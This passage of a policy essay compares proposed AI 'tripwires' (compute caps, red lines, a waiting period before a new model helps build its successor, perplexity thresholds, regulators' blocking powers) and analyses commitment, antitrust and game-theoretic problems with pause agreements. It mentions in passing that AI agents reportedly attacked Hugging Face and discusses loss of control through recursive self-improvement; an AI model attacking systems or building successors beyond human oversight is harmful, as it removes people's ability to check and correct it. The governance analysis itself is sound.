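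This is perhaps the most automatic of the proposals, because nobody at a company has to decide to honor a promise. One reason to want an automatic response is speed. Regulatory proposals often mention a ceiling of $10^{20}$ operations per second for a cluster and $10^{25}$ FLOP for a training run. A cluster running steadily at the first limit would reach the second in $10^{5}$ seconds, or about 28 hours, which is too short for most committees to convene.

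Al Ramiah and colleagues reject capability tests as the main trigger because a test can't reveal a danger that nobody has thought of. But they want to use tests to keep the compute ceiling up to date. As algorithms improve, developers can get the same performance from less compute, so a fixed ceiling allows increasingly capable models. They propose running a broad set of tests and lowering the ceiling when a model matches earlier performance with less compute. For instance, if a new model needed only a quarter of the compute, a ceiling of $10^{25}$ FLOP might fall to $2.5 \times 10^{24}$. An expert panel would adjust the ceiling, and would need to leave a generous safety margin while the tests remain imprecise.

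Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that the engineering is not ready, particularly the changes to hardware, and they don't assume that the political will exists. They take the nuclear non-proliferation regime as a model but concede that it has struggled to enforce its rules against countries such as North Korea. An automatic shutdown triggered by a count of operations could also stop harmless runs, because a dangerous run of the same size would produce the same count. Such a system would need either an appeal process or a high tolerance for lost work.

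### Red lines

A red line, an act that everyone agrees nobody may do, is simpler than these schemes. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched during the 80th session of the UN General Assembly, asks governments to agree on such lines by the end of 2026 and to make them "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". It has more than 300 prominent signatories, including former heads of state, Nobel laureates and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

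The campaign gives examples but endorses none of them. One would keep AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons. Another would ban the "uncontrolled release" of cyberattack agents capable of disrupting critical infrastructure. A third would ban deploying systems that are demonstrably more persuasive than human experts and are used to manipulate large populations.

As tripwires, most of these are incomplete. The nuclear example is clear about what is forbidden, but a violation would be a closely guarded secret. The persuasion example has a measurable trigger, performance above expert level, but adds a condition about use that someone would have to judge case by case. The cyberattack example leaves unclear how much control over the agents would make a release acceptable. The examples also leave out how other governments should respond after someone crosses a line.

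The campaign says that scientists and diplomats have to work out the definitions together, and that red lines are the minimum even rival states can agree on. It is reasonable to agree on red lines first and define them later. But a government that signed the current list would be accepting a prohibition without knowing what it had promised to do about a breach.

### A waiting period before a model helps build the next one

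In autumn 2026 the developers made their own proposals. In his first essay, in September, Amodei asked for outside evaluators inside each company, coordination among democratic countries and their developers, and coordination with China. According to the Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, his two reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He thought that slowing down by even a year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if researchers used the time well.

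His second essay, on November 30, outlines a law for frontier companies. Two of its five principles work as tripwires.

One proposed trigger is a waiting period. A developer that had trained a much more capable model could not use it to advance the next frontier models for the first 60 to 90 days, except for safety work. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that a qualified agency could extend the period. The wait would therefore end automatically unless the agency extended it, which improves on the fixed 30-day pause.

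The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor with no human involvement. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a reactor. He thinks AI can't yet build its successor alone but may soon be able to.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version that covers any newly trained model that "advances the frontier". *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes it as experimental. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that the company may lengthen it over time.

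How much would such a rule slow anyone down? During the wait, the developer's older models can still do research. Suppose that the new model would make that research go $r$ times as fast as the old one does. If the new model is otherwise ready to start at once, a wait of $W$ days costs

$$\text{delay} = W\left(1 - \frac{1}{r}\right)$$

If a new model speeds research up by a quarter ($r = 1.25$), a 14-day wait delays progress by less than three days, and a 90-day wait by 18. If it speeds research up tenfold, the delays are about 13 and 81 days. So the rule delays progress only slightly when each model is somewhat more useful than the last, but by nearly the full wait in the runaway case that Amodei is worried about. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help. That compares AI help with none, so the gain from a single new generation is probably smaller.

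Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, calls the proposed periods "too fast" and says nothing in the plan would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically (Common Dreams, 2026). The arithmetic supports him for the near term. Even in the runaway case, a 90-day wait would permit about four generations of model a year, and a 14-day wait would permit 26. Whether four a year is safe depends on how much each generation improves on the last, which the rule doesn't limit.

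The trigger is also loosely defined. Someone has to judge whether a model is "much more capable" or "advances the frontier", and under the 14-day rule Anthropic makes that judgment. A developer could release many small improvements without any one of them activating the trigger. The exemption for safety work also needs policing, because research on monitoring a model or making it follow instructions often makes the model more useful.

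### A power to block training

The other tripwire in Amodei's plan would let regulators block a model's release, training or internal use if the risk was unacceptable. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine frontier models for risks in biology, cybersecurity, national security and loss of control. A qualified agency would also set capability thresholds, and developers could not train or deploy a model that crossed one without a matching improvement in safety. Amodei prefers this to a cap on compute. According to Diario TI, he proposes no values for the thresholds.

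This is the strongest power that any leading developer has offered to accept, and unlike most existing rules, it would apply before release. But it applies to each company separately, so if a regulator blocked Anthropic's model, Google could keep training, although the same thresholds would eventually apply to Google.

Critics doubt the regulator would know when to use it. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, of the AI Futures Project, argue that nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model might become. Judging models one at a time could therefore give companies "a stamp of approval" for continuing to act dangerously. The blogger thezvi supports mandatory risk reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* but suspects a company could game them. He notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy California's SB 53 and keeps a separate policy for its real decisions.

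To address this sort of worry, Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the access of an employee, much as bank supervisors work inside banks. They could notice if the company's practice differed from the report. thezvi thinks the laboratories have so far given evaluators less than the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. If he is right, the regulator would depend on the company for much of its evidence.

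Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, likes many of the proposals but doubts that Anthropic will fight for them. He says the only federal bill the company's lobbyists have promoted was an industry draft from October, which would have preempted certain state laws and restricted the government's power to block dangerous models unless they posed imminent catastrophic harm. Amodei now says that a federal law should mainly set a floor that states can exceed, and that passing one will be among his top priorities.

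Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, so it was not a tripwire. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and November 18, which shows that a developer that slows down alone can expect competitors to keep releasing models.

### Shared thresholds without an enforcer

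OpenAI published its plan, *People must remain in control of the future*, within hours of Amodei's. In it, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, develop an idea that Pachocki had presented on November 22. They propose limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. The limits would rise as safety techniques and human abilities improved. A developer could pass each capability threshold only after showing that it had sufficient safeguards.

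The main measure would be perplexity, which OpenAI calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For a text of $N$ words, or pieces of words, $x_1, \ldots, x_N$,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})\right)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. If the model gives every correct word a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4. A better model has a lower perplexity, so a developer would meet the threshold when the figure fell below a stated value. Altman and Brockman would use other evaluations alongside it, which they need to do, because by Pachocki's own account perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories.

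The safeguards for the first threshold would concern monitorability, meaning whether people can still follow what a model is doing. This is a sensible place to begin, because developers who can no longer tell what their models are doing will have trouble demonstrating any other safeguard.

Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the essay doesn't say where the first limit lies, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that ignored the limit. The essay also gives governments no specific role. In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot.

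The argument for publishing an idea at this stage is that a common rule requires a common measure first. OpenAI has committed to publishing its own perplexity figures, which rivals could use to judge its progress, and Diario TI reports that Amodei welcomed this as a step toward a shared measure. In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, which put it at a real competitive disadvantage. It says that it increasingly makes such decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards, a problem that a joint trigger is meant to solve.

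### Britain's plan for the G20

On the day both essays appeared, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. He wants the G20 to agree on a "Manchester Compact" at a summit. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* dates the summit to November 27–28, 2027, about eleven months after the red-lines campaign's deadline.

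10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails. People should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, and the public should be confident that AI is a force for good.

None of these is a trigger or specifies when a government should act. The details could still come from Britain's AI Security Institute, which is to publish proposed international standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the institute told Burnham that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems, though it remained highly uncertain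 about the course of events. Burnham said that the world could not wait until the leaders met in 2027.

The table compares the proposals. In the last column, a competitor has to stop only if another developer's model can halt its work.

| Proposal | Trigger | Response | Who certifies | Must a competitor stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated pausing | Failed capability tests | Pause until safety thresholds are met | Developer, shared auditor or government, depending on the version | Yes |
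| Conditional treaty | Compute, then an adverse audit | Governments pause the model's development | AI safety institutes | No |
| MIRI's draft | Compute | Monitoring, then prohibition | Treaty inspectors | No, but the same cap covers everyone |
| Compute Pause Button | Compute | Hardware shutdown or loss of license | Chips and inspectors | No, but the same cap covers everyone |
| Red lines | Not yet defined | Not yet defined | Not yet defined | Not stated |
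| Amodei's waiting period | A much more capable new model | 60 to 90 days without using it on successors | Not stated; an agency may extend it | No |
| Amodei's blocking power | Unacceptable risk, or capability without matching safety | Government blocks training, release or internal use | Agencies or licensed testers | No |
| OpenAI's thresholds | Perplexity and other tests | No further progress until safeguards are shown | Not stated | Not stated |
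| Manchester Compact | None so far | None so far | Independent experts | No |

Most of these are common rules that apply to each developer separately. A common rule removes much of the penalty for being careful, because every company expects to face it. But it can't stop a second developer while the first one's strange result is still being examined. The parties would need something like coordinated pausing to do that.

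### Capture, a ban and China

Some opponents think that the developers are writing rules for their own benefit. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to achieve regulatory capture, in which companies steer a regulator toward serving them instead of the public. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, made a related complaint about Amodei's second essay. He argued that if rules cover only laboratories that can afford large legal teams, those laboratories will write the rules and shut out competitors. He also objected that Amodei said nothing about controlling the officials who would hold the kill switch.

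Amodei would exempt smaller companies, which answers the simplest form of the charge, but the exemption doesn't help a startup that wants to reach the frontier. If the leading companies have already passed the threshold and already have the required safeguards, the rule could keep a newcomer out for years. Le Pogam's point about officials is harder to answer, and it applies to any design with a single certifier. A shared rule for appeals would help, as would publishing the evidence behind each decision to block a model.

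Others think the proposals are much too weak. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal regulations were in place. Sanders argued that someone racing toward a cliff should brake, not merely ease off the gas. His argument applies to tripwires because they work only if testers recognize a dangerous model before it does harm. If testers can't be trusted to do that, it is safer not to build the model.

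Amodei replies that a halt is "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely. thezvi asks whether he would still oppose a pause that bound every relevant country and company. The question is fair, because such a pause would remove the first of his reasons and leave only the other two. A ban also has the problem of measurement, because someone would have to decide which models surpass human intellect, and a developer would want to know before spending several billion dollars on one.

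Beijing has rejected slowing down, and a law that binds only American developers would let their Chinese rivals catch up. Amodei says that American laboratories are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead. If research became fully automated, two 90-day waits would use up six months of that lead. To protect it, he wants Congress to pass three bills, listed by The National, that would tighten controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. He would also block China's remote access to data centers and improve the protection of model weights. If the controls hold, these measures could make time for the waiting periods. But the United States would be asking China to cooperate on safety while restricting its supply of chips, and Chinese officials could reasonably doubt that the request was sincere.

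### When rivals agree to slow down

Companies could sign an agreement with one another instead of waiting for a law, but in the United States this might be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or limit output, without considering their benefits. They judge most others by weighing their effects on competition. Holland & Knight warned that an agreement to slow down could count as a limit on output.

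A safety motive may not protect an agreement between developers to pause from an antitrust challenge. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court rejected this defense because antitrust law is based on the assumption that competition serves the public, and the Court left any exceptions to Congress. Developers could try to distinguish their case, for example by showing that a short pause for testing would not reduce competition between them. The risk would be considerable, since private plaintiffs who win an antitrust case can recover three times their losses.

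The four versions of coordinated pausing carry different levels of antitrust risk. A developer that pauses on its own, under public pressure, has made no agreement with its competitors. The risk is highest when developers promise one another to pause. A shared auditor doesn't remove the risk, because competitors can reach an unlawful agreement through an intermediary. The auditor would have to keep each company's plans and test results from the others except where the scheme required sharing them. If a statute requires everyone to pause, companies that obey it are not conspiring. They may also lobby for such a statute together, since US antitrust law generally protects joint petitions to the government.

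OpenAI's proposal falls somewhere in between. Competitors often set technical standards jointly, so agreeing on how to measure perplexity would probably cause little trouble. But agreeing not to go past a given figure until certain safeguards exist is closer to a limit on output. Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support".

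That support could take several forms. The Justice Department can issue a business review letter, which tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan they have described. This is relatively quick, but it doesn't stop private plaintiffs or state attorneys general from suing. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act goes further by allowing the government to sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defense, and it gives participants who follow the rules a defense against antitrust claims. Using it would require showing that an AI pause serves national defense. Congress could also pass a narrow exemption that named the trigger, the activities to stop and the longest permitted pause, so that companies could not use a safety test as cover for dividing the market.

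An American antitrust exemption would not protect developers in the EU, where Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits similar agreements. Developers that sell worldwide might need permission from more than one authority, and they would need it before one of their models failed a test.

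## When does a commitment made in advance calm a crisis?

Even with permission from every antitrust authority, a developer that promises in March to halt after a failed test can change its mind when a model fails in October. Its rivals know this, so they may keep their own runs going. Economists and political scientists developed a theory of such promises during the Cold War, mostly by thinking about threats of war. The theory explains why others might believe a commitment and how a commitment that everyone believes can make a crisis worse.

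### Why it can help to give up a choice

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling describes a buyer who gets a better price by making one of his own options worse. The buyer wants to pay $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. Telling the seller that $16,000 is his limit achieves little, because any buyer would say so. But suppose he makes an enforceable bet with a third party and will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At a price of $17,000, he would gain $3,000 on the house but lose $5,000 on the bet, so he will refuse. A seller who knows about the bet and values the house at less than $16,000 should accept his offer.

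Schelling applied the same reasoning to governments. Dan Reiter (2025), in the *Introduction* to his book *Untied Hands*, quotes Schelling's 1956 advice that a credible threat should "leave as little room as possible for judgment or discretion". Reiter sorts the ways of doing this into five groups: risking accidental escalation, making treaties and public pledges, stationing tripwire forces abroad, having or feigning a mad leader, and handing the response to a machine. The extreme case is the doomsday machine in *Dr. Strangelove*, a film Schelling advised on. The machine would automatically wipe out humanity if anyone attacked its owner.

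A commitment to pause is a promise. Schelling pointed out that a successful threat never has to be carried out, whereas a successful promise requires its maker to give something up each time the condition is met. The temptation to break a commitment to pause is therefore greatest just when the other parties are relying on it.

A commitment made in advance lets the other parties predict what the promiser will do. Parties to a crisis tend to prepare for the worst the others might do, and those preparations can look like aggression. A rival that knows a developer will halt after a failed test, and knows what will let it restart, has less to prepare for.

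Threats can work with less certainty. Suppose a country would lose 20 by giving way in a dispute and 1,000 by going to war. Nobody will believe a threat to start the war deliberately. But the country can take a step, such as moving troops close to a border, that carries a 1 percent risk of war. Its average loss from that step is 10, less than it would lose by giving way, and the opponent faces the same risk. Schelling called this a threat that leaves something to chance. A government that hints it may sabotage a foreign data center, without saying when, makes a threat of this kind. The hint may deter the foreign developer but is unlikely to calm it, since the developer has to be ready for sabotage at any time.

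Commitments can also prevent an agreement when they are incompatible. If the seller of the house has made his own bet never to accept less than $18,000, there will be no sale, although without the bets both men would have gained from a price of $17,000. Something similar could happen if a developer has promised its investors a release date and a government has promised voters a halt. Parties that negotiate a joint trigger can at least check that their promises are compatible and that one party's response won't set off another's.

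### Two games about pausing

Suppose a model fails a test, and two developers must each decide whether to pause or race without seeing the other's choice. The table gives one developer's payoffs; higher numbers are better. The two games differ only in what a developer gains by racing while its rival pauses.

| The developer's choice | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause (both games) | 3 | 0 |
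| Race, in the assurance game | 2 | 1 |
| Race, in the prisoner's dilemma | 4 | 1 |

In the assurance game, a joint pause is the best outcome for both developers, but pausing alone is the worst. If a developer thinks its rival will pause with probability $p$, it expects $3p$ from pausing and $2p + (1-p) = 1 + p$ from racing. It should pause if

$$3p \geq 1 + p, \quad \text{or} \quad p \geq \tfrac{1}{2}$$

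Racing has the higher expected payoff at $p = 0.4$ (1.4, against 1.2 for pausing), but pausing does at $p = 0.6$ (1.8, against 1.6 for racing). Two cautious companies could therefore end up racing only because each doubts that the other will pause. A joint trigger raises $p$ by naming the event and the response beforehand, so after a failed test neither developer has to guess what the other considers a good enough reason to stop. Once both expect a pause, neither gains by racing, so the rule needs no inspectors or fines.

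The trust required depends on the value assigned to each outcome. If pausing alone is worth −3 instead of 0, a developer must be 80 percent sure that its rival will pause. More trust is also needed when there are more parties. Suppose the value is 0 again, but there are four developers and one racer is enough to spoil the pause. Each developer must then believe there is at least a 50 percent chance that the other three will all pause. If those three decide independently and are equally likely to pause, each must do so with a probability of about 79 percent.

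A promise alone does little to raise $p$. A developer that plans to race still gets 2 instead of 1 if its rival pauses, so it would promise to pause too. The rival has better evidence if the developer does something a racer would avoid, such as letting a shared auditor report whether its runs have stopped.

The prisoner's dilemma is harder. Racing now pays 1 more than pausing whatever the rival does (4 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so a developer that is certain its rival will pause still does better by racing. A trigger on its own merely tells each developer when its rival is supposed to stop. The pact needs a penalty. If the others detect a breach with probability $d$ and the penalty is $F$, racing against a pauser is no better than pausing when

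$$4 - dF \leq 3, \quad \text{or} \quad dF \geq 1$$

If the chance of detection is 25 percent, the penalty must be at least 4, which takes away everything a developer gains by racing while its rival pauses. If the chance is 10 percent, the penalty must be at least 10, which is more than any outcome in the game is worth. By that standard, the fines under California's SB 53 look very small.

Most real pacts would release a party whose partner has already broken the deal. Suppose that the penalty applies only to a developer that races while its rival pauses. The developer should then pause if

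$$p \geq \frac{1}{dF}$$

If the expected penalty $dF$ is exactly 1, the developer has to be certain that its rival will pause before pausing is worthwhile. If the penalty is 2, the payoff from racing while the rival pauses falls to $4 - 2 = 2$. This turns the prisoner's dilemma back into the assurance game, and a 50% chance that the rival will pause is enough. A commitment can therefore include an escape clause, but it then needs a larger penalty or more trust.

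The penalty can also be the loss of future cooperation. Suppose the situation recurs, and both developers race forever after either one breaks the pact. A developer that values each round at a fraction $\delta$ of the one before compares a steady 3 with a single 4 followed by 1s:

$$\frac{3}{1-\delta} \geq 4 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}, \quad \text{or} \quad \delta \geq \tfrac{1}{3}$$

This is not demanding, but it assumes that the rival sees the breach quickly and that there will be more rounds. A developer that expects one breach to give it an unbeatable lead has little reason to care about later rounds.

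It is hard to know which game real developers are playing. OpenAI's complaint that it pauses without knowing whether others follow comparable standards fits the assurance game, while the fear that a rival will use a few months' lead to automate its research fits the prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs could shift over time, since a short lead is worth more if models can build their successors. A pact that sets a trigger without detection or a penalty can solve the assurance game but not the prisoner's dilemma, so it might work well for years and then fail when the models become most dangerous.

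### How to make a promise believable

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways for leaders to make their intentions believable. They can tie their hands by creating a penalty that they will suffer only if they fail to follow through. His main example is the audience cost, the political punishment for a leader who breaks a public commitment. Or they can sink costs by spending money at the outset, for example on mobilizing troops.

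A developer would tie its hands by posting a bond that it forfeits if it ignores its declared trigger. Anthropic's six-week training delay is closer to a sunk cost. It shows that Anthropic was willing to give something up, but the company can't recover the time whatever it does next.

In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. They do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, even though tying their hands creates a greater overall risk of war. For example, suppose a leader would lose 20 by backing down and 50 by fighting. If he stays silent, his opponent challenges him and he backs down, losing 20. Now suppose a public vow adds 40 to his loss from backing down. He would then rather fight, because he would lose 50 instead of 60. If that prospect stops nine opponents in ten, his average loss falls to 5, but the risk of war rises from zero to one in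 ten. If he had sunk 40 beforehand instead, he would still back down when challenged, because he would have lost the 40 either way.

In the tenth case, the opponent is not deterred, and the commitment draws the leader into a war he would otherwise have avoided.

Later work complicates the distinction. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, points out that mobilizing troops does both things, because it costs money now and improves the odds of winning a war. Leaders sometimes bluff in his model, which includes both effects, so an expensive gesture is weaker evidence than Fearon's result suggests. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, applies the distinction to those institutions, which might change what states do or only signal what they already intended. If an AI treaty only identifies the countries that would have paused anyway, it can help them trust one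 another, but it does nothing about a country that wants to race.

### Can a dominant power bind itself?

The hardest test of these ideas is a country that expects to become too strong for anyone to punish. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could persuade its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, since rivals who expected such a threat might attack first. Patell and Guest doubt that AI will necessarily make anyone that strong, but rivals could act on the fear that it will.

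They consider four kinds of costly signal, which differ in when the country pays and whether its later conduct affects the bill.

| Signal | When the country pays | Effect of its later conduct | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Pays only if it breaks its word | Public pledge |
| Sunk cost | At once | None | Mobilizing troops |
| Installment cost | Later | None | Upkeep of a foreign base |
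| Reducible cost | At once | Recovers the cost by keeping its word | Assets in escrow |

Their model has three steps. The United States, which is either restrained or aggressive, sends a signal. A rival that cannot tell which type it faces decides whether to start a preventive war costing each side $c$. If there is no war, the United States gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to exploit it. Exploiting it is worth $V_D$ to an aggressive United States and nothing to a restrained one. If the United States has tied its hands, it also pays $m$ for breaking its promise. Both types then refrain, and the rival has no reason to attack, if and only if

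$$V_D \leq m$$

Suppose dominance is worth 100. With a penalty of 60, an aggressive United States would still gain 40 by breaking its word. With a penalty of 100, it would gain nothing, so its rival no longer needs to know whether the United States is aggressive. This is the same condition as in the prisoner's dilemma, with certain detection and a much larger prize.

Sunk costs are less effective as signals here than in Fearon's model. If war costs 50, a restrained United States would spend up to 50 on a signal that prevented it. An aggressive one would spend up to 150, because it would also win dominance. So a costly display of goodwill can't reassure the rival, because an aggressive United States would spend more on it than a restrained one. Installment costs have the same defect.

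Patell and Guest identify two further problems, which even a sincere promise today doesn't solve. A penalty that looks huge now may seem trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and more powerful, and foreign opinion may matter little to a country that has outgrown the international system. A country's intentions can also change, because new leaders take over or because power changes the current ones.

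One proposal for the near term is a set of modest measures that might together make a difference. The government could keep talking to its rivals, appoint officials with a record of restraint, require that Congress be consulted before a first strike, and write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how AI models should behave. The consultation requirement would need careful wording. One earlier bill defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involves members of the armed forces and lasts, or is expected to last, more than a week, so a fast attack by autonomous weapons might not qualify.

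A stronger option, called a foreclosure guarantee, makes the forbidden act difficult or impossible. For example, the United States could build only models that lack dangerous military capabilities or that refuse to use them. Rivals would have to verify both that the known models meet this standard and that no secret model exists. The guarantee would also have to cover weapons the models helped invent and any successor models they helped build.

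They also examine three speculative mechanisms. The first is escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable that the United States loses if it breaks its promise. A deposit returned on a fixed date is a poor guarantee, since the United States can wait to get it back and then attack. Patell and Guest therefore suggest placing AI chips in a jurisdiction where the United States has little control. The United States could still use the chips remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them after a breach. The deposit would have to be very large, and a dominant country might take the chips back by force unless the host destroyed them first.

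Active shields are weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. The owner would have reason to fool the sensors to unlock the weapons, and its enemies would have reason to fool them to keep the weapons locked. A limit on location would be easier to enforce than a limit on purpose, because a missile's sensors can detect its location more reliably than an attack on its owner.

Automatic degradation is the closest to a tripwire. Detecting an American first strike would automatically lock or destroy key American assets, for instance by cutting the power to military data centers. Patell and Guest compare this with the UN Security Council's 2015 resolution on Iran's nuclear program. Under that resolution, sanctions return a set time after a complaint of serious noncompliance unless the Council votes to continue relief, and any permanent member can veto that vote. It is hard to decide whether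 anyone should be able to interrupt an automatic penalty, because a powerful country could abuse an override, but without one a false alarm could cause a disaster.

They think it very unlikely that the United States would accept such constraints today, and they do not claim that it should. They are more hopeful about less extreme cases. If rivals are unsure that a decisive advantage is possible, or expect to catch up later, modest reassurance could be enough to keep them from attacking. That seems right, and escrow also looks useful for an ordinary pact between developers. It may be hard to fine a company that has just won a race, but a third party that already holds the company's deposit only has to keep it.

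### The commitment trap

In a 2000 article, the political scientist Scott Sagan described a danger he called the commitment trap. American officials had hinted that the United States might answer a chemical or biological attack with nuclear weapons. Sagan accepted that this could deter some attacks. But if an attack came anyway, a president might feel compelled to use nuclear weapons to protect the country's credibility, even if he would otherwise have ruled them out.

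The net effect depends on two probabilities. Suppose that without the threat there is a 10 percent chance of an attack and a 10 percent chance that the president answers one with nuclear weapons. The overall risk of nuclear use is 1 percent. If the threat halves the chance of an attack but raises the chance of a nuclear response to 50 percent, the overall risk becomes

$$0.05 \times 0.50 = 2.5\%$$

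A threat of nuclear response could lead to fewer attacks but more nuclear wars. It reduces the risk of nuclear use only if it cuts the chance of an attack by a larger factor than it raises the chance of a nuclear response to one.

For AI, the commitment trap is a fairly weak argument against promising a 30-day pause but a strong one against promising an attack. A developer caught in the trap might pause a harmless training run to protect its reputation, and lose money and time. A government that has promised to sabotage any laboratory that crosses a threshold might attack another country on evidence it doesn't trust.

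Reiter thinks governments rarely bind themselves in advance because they understand the danger and want to be able to stay out of what he calls "the wrong war". He finds that every alliance treaty since 1945 is worded flexibly enough to let a member stay out of a war, and that no member has clearly violated one, largely because the treaties require so little. One exception to this pattern is President Johnson's belief in 1964 that an alliance obliged the United States to defend South Vietnam. Reiter also argues that no government has let a computer start a war. Even the Soviet Perimeter system, often called "Dead Hand", did not have that power.

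Fearon wrote that leaders should generally prefer tying hands to sinking costs, but Reiter finds the opposite preference. One possible reason is that leaders do not trust their own forecasts. A modeler can assign a cost to war, but a leader making a promise that they may have to keep in ten years doesn't know who the enemy will be or what the war will be about. AI companies face similar uncertainty, which may be one reason their policies contain so many escape clauses.

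Reiter limits his claim to commitments to go to war. He expects people to bind themselves more readily where inflexibility does less harm, as in constitutions and criminal sentencing guidelines. An agreement to pause training probably belongs with these if the pause is short.

### Do tripwire forces deter anyone?

Tripwire forces are the most studied commitment of this kind. *The Truth About Tripwires*, by Reiter and the political scientist Paul Poast, makes two objections to them. The deaths of a few soldiers may not produce a demand for war. Even if they would, an attacker may expect to win so quickly that intervention comes too late (a fait accompli).

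Several cases support the first objection. American forces eventually left Lebanon after losses in Beirut in 1983, and Somalia after losses in Mogadishu in 1993, without a public backlash. German submarine attacks on two American destroyers in October 1941 killed 126 Americans, but President Roosevelt ordered no retaliation, and naval recruitment fell by 15 percent.

Korea is the main case for the second. In March 1949, the North Korean leader Kim Il Sung asked Stalin to support an invasion of the South. Stalin first asked how many American troops were there. Kim estimated up to 20,000, plus a South Korean army of 60,000, and Stalin refused. By September, North Korea estimated that between 500 and 2,400 Americans remained. Stalin approved the invasion in April 1950, after Kim assured him that it would be over within days. Stalin told Kim that the Americans "should not have time to come to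 their senses".

The comparison is suggestive, but other things changed besides the number of troops. In 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first nuclear weapon and the Communists won in China, and either event might have made Stalin bolder. Reiter and Poast do not claim that the withdrawal alone caused the war.

In their other case, a counterfactual, they argue that a substantial British force in Belgium before July 1914 could have deterred Germany, whose plan for defeating France depended on crossing Belgium fast. The Belgian chief of staff thought the fortress city of Liège needed 60,000 defenders, but it had 25,000 when the Germans attacked. They think a token force would not have worked because German generals already expected Britain to join the war and thought its army would arrive too late. Their argument is plausible but untestable, and Belgium's neutrality made such a deployment politically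 difficult.

Schelling's best example, the West Berlin garrison, also looks less convincing than it did. Soviet and East German archives show no plan to invade West Berlin, so Reiter and Poast conclude that the garrison had no attack to deter. A defender of Schelling could reply that the archives would look the same if the garrison had been a fully effective deterrent, because officials don't usually plan attacks they have already ruled out.

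### What the surveys found

It is easier to study whether the public would demand war after an attack on a tripwire force. In *The Truth About Tripwires*, Reiter and Poast describe an experiment in which Michael Tomz gave participants a story about a president who threatened to expel an invader and then did nothing. Participants disapproved more if the story said that 20 Americans had died in the initial fighting. Graeme Davies and Robert Johns found a similar effect in Britain, using a story about captured soldiers in which four British pilots died. These results favor the tripwire theory, but in both stories the leader had failed to carry out an explicit threat.

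Paul Musgrave and Steven Ward tested the theory more directly in *Testing Tripwire Theory Using Survey Experiments* (2021), using two experiments to see how hypothetical attacks on American troops overseas affected support for escalation. The attacks increased support only modestly. Their published article, *The tripwire effect* (2023), combines vignettes, short stories that differ in a chosen detail, with a conjoint design, which varies many features of a scenario at random to separate their effects. They conclude that the tripwire effect is "at best, far weaker" than analysts and policymakers commonly assume.

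Hot Air's *How do we know if U.S. troops in South Korea are a viable tripwire?* (2018) reprints figures from a survey of this type. Support for defending a country under attack was about 3 percentage points higher if American troops were stationed there, whether a few thousand or tens of thousands. An alliance treaty added about 5 points, as did approval by the UN Security Council. The roughly equal effect of large and small forces fits Schelling's idea that a tripwire force need not be big. But the effect is small, and a treaty, which puts no soldiers at risk, raised support slightly more.

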